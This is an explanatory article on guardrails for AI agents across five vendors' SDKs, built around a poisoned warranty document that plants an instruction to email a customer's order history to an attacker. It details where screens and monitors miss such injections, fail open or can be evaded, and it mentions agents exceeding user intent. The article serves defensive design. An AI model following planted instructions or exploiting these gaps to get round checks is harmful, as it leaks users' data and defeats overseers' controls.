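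Some evidence also suggests that layers help each other. Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, after the retrieved text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the attack method that succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 without the warning succeeded 6.2% of the time with it. The same warning on the older Gemini 2.0 left a success rate of 10.8%. But adding more layers of the same kind may not help much, because Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

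For agents likely to face malicious users, Google recommends combining the Gemini screen with content filters, system instructions and a service that removes sensitive data. All of these work on the text going into or out of the model, so the shop still needs the limit inside its refund tool.

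## How do other vendors' guardrails differ?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft also let developers put checks around an agent's model and tool calls. Their products differ from ADK mainly in which checks run by default and in what happens when a check crashes.

### Where the checks run

OpenAI's Agents SDK (a library for building agents) has guardrails for input, output and tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the chain, and an output guardrail only if its agent is the last. If a shop's reception agent hands a customer to a refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent doesn't run. Tool guardrails run on every call to the tools they are attached to, but they don't work on OpenAI's hosted tools or on the built-in tools for running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises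 developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, much as Google recommends limits inside the tool.

By default, OpenAI's input guardrails run at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail flags the input. For example, a guardrail could correctly flag the $10,000 refund request just after the refund reached the database. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. ADK's before-run and before-model hooks make the agent wait without a setting change.

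Anthropic's Agent SDK has hooks, which are functions that run before or after a tool call, and permission rules that allow a call, deny it or ask for approval. If several hooks apply to a call, the SDK runs them in parallel and follows the strictest decision. One hook therefore can't disable another's check, whereas a caching plugin can do so in ADK.

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is a set of filters for models on Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform. A developer who builds an agent with Amazon's Strands Agents SDK attaches a guardrail to the model to check prompts and responses. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that this leaves the tools' inputs and outputs unchecked, and provides sample hooks that check them.

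Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, can check four things: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. It uses trained classifiers, including Prompt Shields, which look for attacks in users' messages and in documents. The two tool checks are still in preview, and Microsoft applies its agent guardrails only to agents built in the Foundry Agent Service. An agent built with Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source library, and run elsewhere should get only the checks on the underlying model.

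| Product | Who or what judges | Does the agent wait for the check? | Are tool results screened by default? | What if the check itself fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Developer's code, a prompted Gemini model or Model Armor | Yes | No | An uncaught plugin error reaches the developer's code; a callback that catches the error and returns None lets the step proceed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Developer's code, which can call a model | Not for input checks, unless the developer changes the setting; yes for tool checks | No | In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, the item passes by default |
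| Anthropic Agent SDK | Developer's code and permission rules; a classifier model in "auto" mode | Yes | No, outside auto mode | After a crash, the permission rules decide; a timeout before a tool call blocks it |
| Amazon Bedrock with Strands | Amazon's filters, plus the developer's code | Yes | No | The sample hook has no code for this case |
| Microsoft Foundry | Trained classifiers | Yes, if set to block | No | Microsoft's overview doesn't cover this |

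### The poisoned warranty in each product

By default, none of the five products checks documents returned by tools for planted instructions, such as the warranty document's instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address.

Anthropic's SDK is the only one whose defaults might stop the outgoing message. It denies any tool call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own approval function allows it. But a shop that wants its agent to email customers will probably add the email tool to its list of allowed tools. The SDK then approves a message to the attacker's address without calling the approval function. Hooks still run on allowed calls, so the developer could use one to check the address against the customer's account.

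Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for screening the document. In the sample prompt, the model is instructed to check whether the tool's output contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant or make it do something the user didn't request, regardless of whether they would succeed. This prompt suits the warranty much better than Google's sample instruction, which contains no example of an injection in a tool result. Anthropic tells developers to treat a refusal from Haiku as a detected attack.

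Anthropic also advises developers to wrap outside text in JSON before the agent reads it. An attacker then can't close a quotation mark early and make the rest of the text look like part of the developer's prompt. The model still reads any instructions planted in the text, but they are easier to recognize as data.

A developer building on OpenAI's platform can attach a guardrail to the email tool or require a person to approve each message. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library automates more of the checking. Its ready-made agent can check for prompt injection before and after every tool call, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. A prompted model compares the call, and later the result, with what the user asked for. It should flag a mismatch if a question about a kettle leads to an email containing the customer's order history.

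OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a test of this guardrail on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them misaligned. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned cases with a 1% false-positive rate. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none at that rate, so a developer who switched to it to save money could lose the protection. In OpenAI's example of a misaligned case, the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. An injection that changes only the recipient of an email the user requested would be harder to spot.

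Amazon's sample hooks check both the document and the outgoing call, but they may miss this attack. The hook for tool results applies Bedrock's output policies. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, and the API settings it lists for creating the filter cover only input. The sample therefore probably doesn't run the prompt-attack filter on the warranty. The hook for tool inputs checks each text value separately and skips lists, so if an email tool takes a list of recipients, the address would go unchecked. Even if the hook read the address, Bedrock couldn't determine whether it belonged to the customer.

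Amazon's alternative is more flexible. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that can check for prompt attacks at any point, including after a tool returns a result. The service returns a score from 0 to 1, and the developer's code determines whether to block the text, try again or ask a person.

With Foundry, the developer has to turn on the check for document attacks in tool responses. Microsoft's guided setup does this if the developer answers that the agent calls external tools. It also turns on "spotlighting", which encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. But according to Microsoft's overview, spotlighting has no effect on agents, and an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. A developer who creates a guardrail containing only tool checks would therefore lose the model's checks on the customer's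 messages.

In ADK, the developer would add the Gemini screen or Model Armor to read the document. In all five products, ordinary code works better for checking the outgoing call. If the email tool can send order histories only to the address on the customer's account, the attacker can't receive one this way, even if the warranty fools the model.

### When a check crashes

Anthropic's SDK is stricter when a hook hangs than when it crashes. If a hook that runs before a tool call exceeds its time limit, ten minutes by default, the SDK blocks the call. If the hook crashes, the call moves on to the permission rules, which may allow it. Developers can set the hook to block the call after a crash, but this works only if the hook doesn't catch its own error. If it catches the error and returns an empty object, the SDK treats the call as if the hook had found no problem.

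In ADK, by contrast, an empty dictionary can block the tool, so copying a check from ADK to Anthropic's SDK could turn a refusal into an approval.

OpenAI's Guardrails library lets text through by default if a check can't run, so a misspelled model name could disable a check without raising an error. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", although the strict mode, which raises an error, is safer. For cybersecurity agents, however, OpenAI advises developers to block an action if the review times out.

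A check can also run without errors and do the opposite of what the developer intended. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample guardrail meant to stop customers from using a support agent for math homework. One version, as printed, lets homework through and blocks everything else, while another page has the correct test.

### Outside products for ADK

ADK's plugin system also lets developers add screens from other companies. Google's *Cisco AI Defense plugin for ADK* describes a commercial service that inspects prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results. By default it only logs violations, so the poisoned warranty would still reach the agent unless the developer chose the "enforce" mode. One version lets developers choose whether traffic continues when the service fails, and in Google's example it does.

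Google's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR) guardrail plugin for ADK* describes a free set of pattern-matching rules that need no model or network connection. The plugin checks the user's message, each prompt to the model and the arguments of each tool call. It would check the warranty text when that text entered the next prompt. This avoids the cost and delay of a second model, but an attacker can get past the plugin with wording that no rule covers.

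### Limiting the damage without spotting the attack

All the screens described so far have to recognize something suspicious. Some newer designs instead limit what outside text can cause the agent to do. Microsoft's rule of thumb for this approach is that anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do because of a mistake or an injection.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is one such design. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the customer with the cracked kettle, it would work roughly like this:

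1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's question, but not the warranty. It writes a short program that opens the warranty, finds out whether it covers cracks and tells the customer.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from the warranty, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text and returns the answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. This model can't call any tools.
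4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything that the program computes from the data inherits these restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the record with security policies written in code. If the call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The planted instruction can't add an email to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the warranty. But separating the two models doesn't prevent every attack. Suppose the customer asks the agent to send the order history to the claims address in the warranty, and an attacker has changed that address. The program already includes an email, so the attacker only has to supply the recipient. A policy can stop the message because the record in step 4 shows that the address came from an outside document.

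Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

The security proof covers only the policies someone has written. It doesn't guarantee that the document is accurate, so a tampered warranty could still lead the agent to tell the customer that cracks aren't covered. CaMeL also handles requests such as "follow the repair steps in this manual" poorly, because the privileged model has to plan the steps without reading them.

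Google's Python samples for ADK include a folder named "camel" that developers can use as a starting point. Like the safety plugins in the same collection, it is a demonstration and not an officially supported product.

Microsoft's Agent Framework has an experimental feature called FIDES with similar aims, which currently works only in Python. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the main model choose its steps as it goes. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or specific to a user. Whenever the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive labels. In the kettle case, the warranty is untrusted and the order history is private. If the developer has limited the email tool to public data, FIDES blocks the email even if the warranty has fooled the model.

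By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model with no tools process it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025), the research paper behind FIDES, restricts the quarantined model's answers to a fixed data type. If the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker can't use it to pass on a new instruction.

FIDES depends on correct labels, and Microsoft has described its defaults in two ways. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warned in May that the output of a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. Even under the stricter default, if the developer forgets to mark the order history as private, FIDES treats it as public and the limit on the email tool doesn't apply. A separate setting, which blocks the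 tool once the agent has read anything untrusted, would still stop the message.

That setting can also block legitimate work. Once the agent has read the warranty, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted, so the same setting on a refund tool would block a valid $149 refund. The developer can set FIDES to require human approval instead, but people may give it out of habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests.

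### Reviewers that don't read the attacker's text

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes how Google reviews the actions of the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. A Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The Critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent gets feedback and can try another plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

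Chrome's Critic resembles the most successful defence in Shi and colleagues' tests of Gemini, where the judge also never read the retrieved text. A separate classifier scans web pages for injections, and Chrome restricts which websites the agent can read from or act on during a task.

Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, also uses models as screens. One model scans tool results and adds a warning if they look like an attack. Another decides whether to allow each risky action, and it reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that text planted in them can't influence the decision, and the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to approve something dangerous.

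The reviewer works in two stages: a quick first check that errs towards blocking, then a more careful check of the actions flagged by the first. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised missed attempts to 5.7%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In those missed cases, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

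A reviewer that can't see tool results also lacks some useful evidence. If the agent cancels an order that the customer never mentioned by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got the number from the shop's database or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for better protection against injections.
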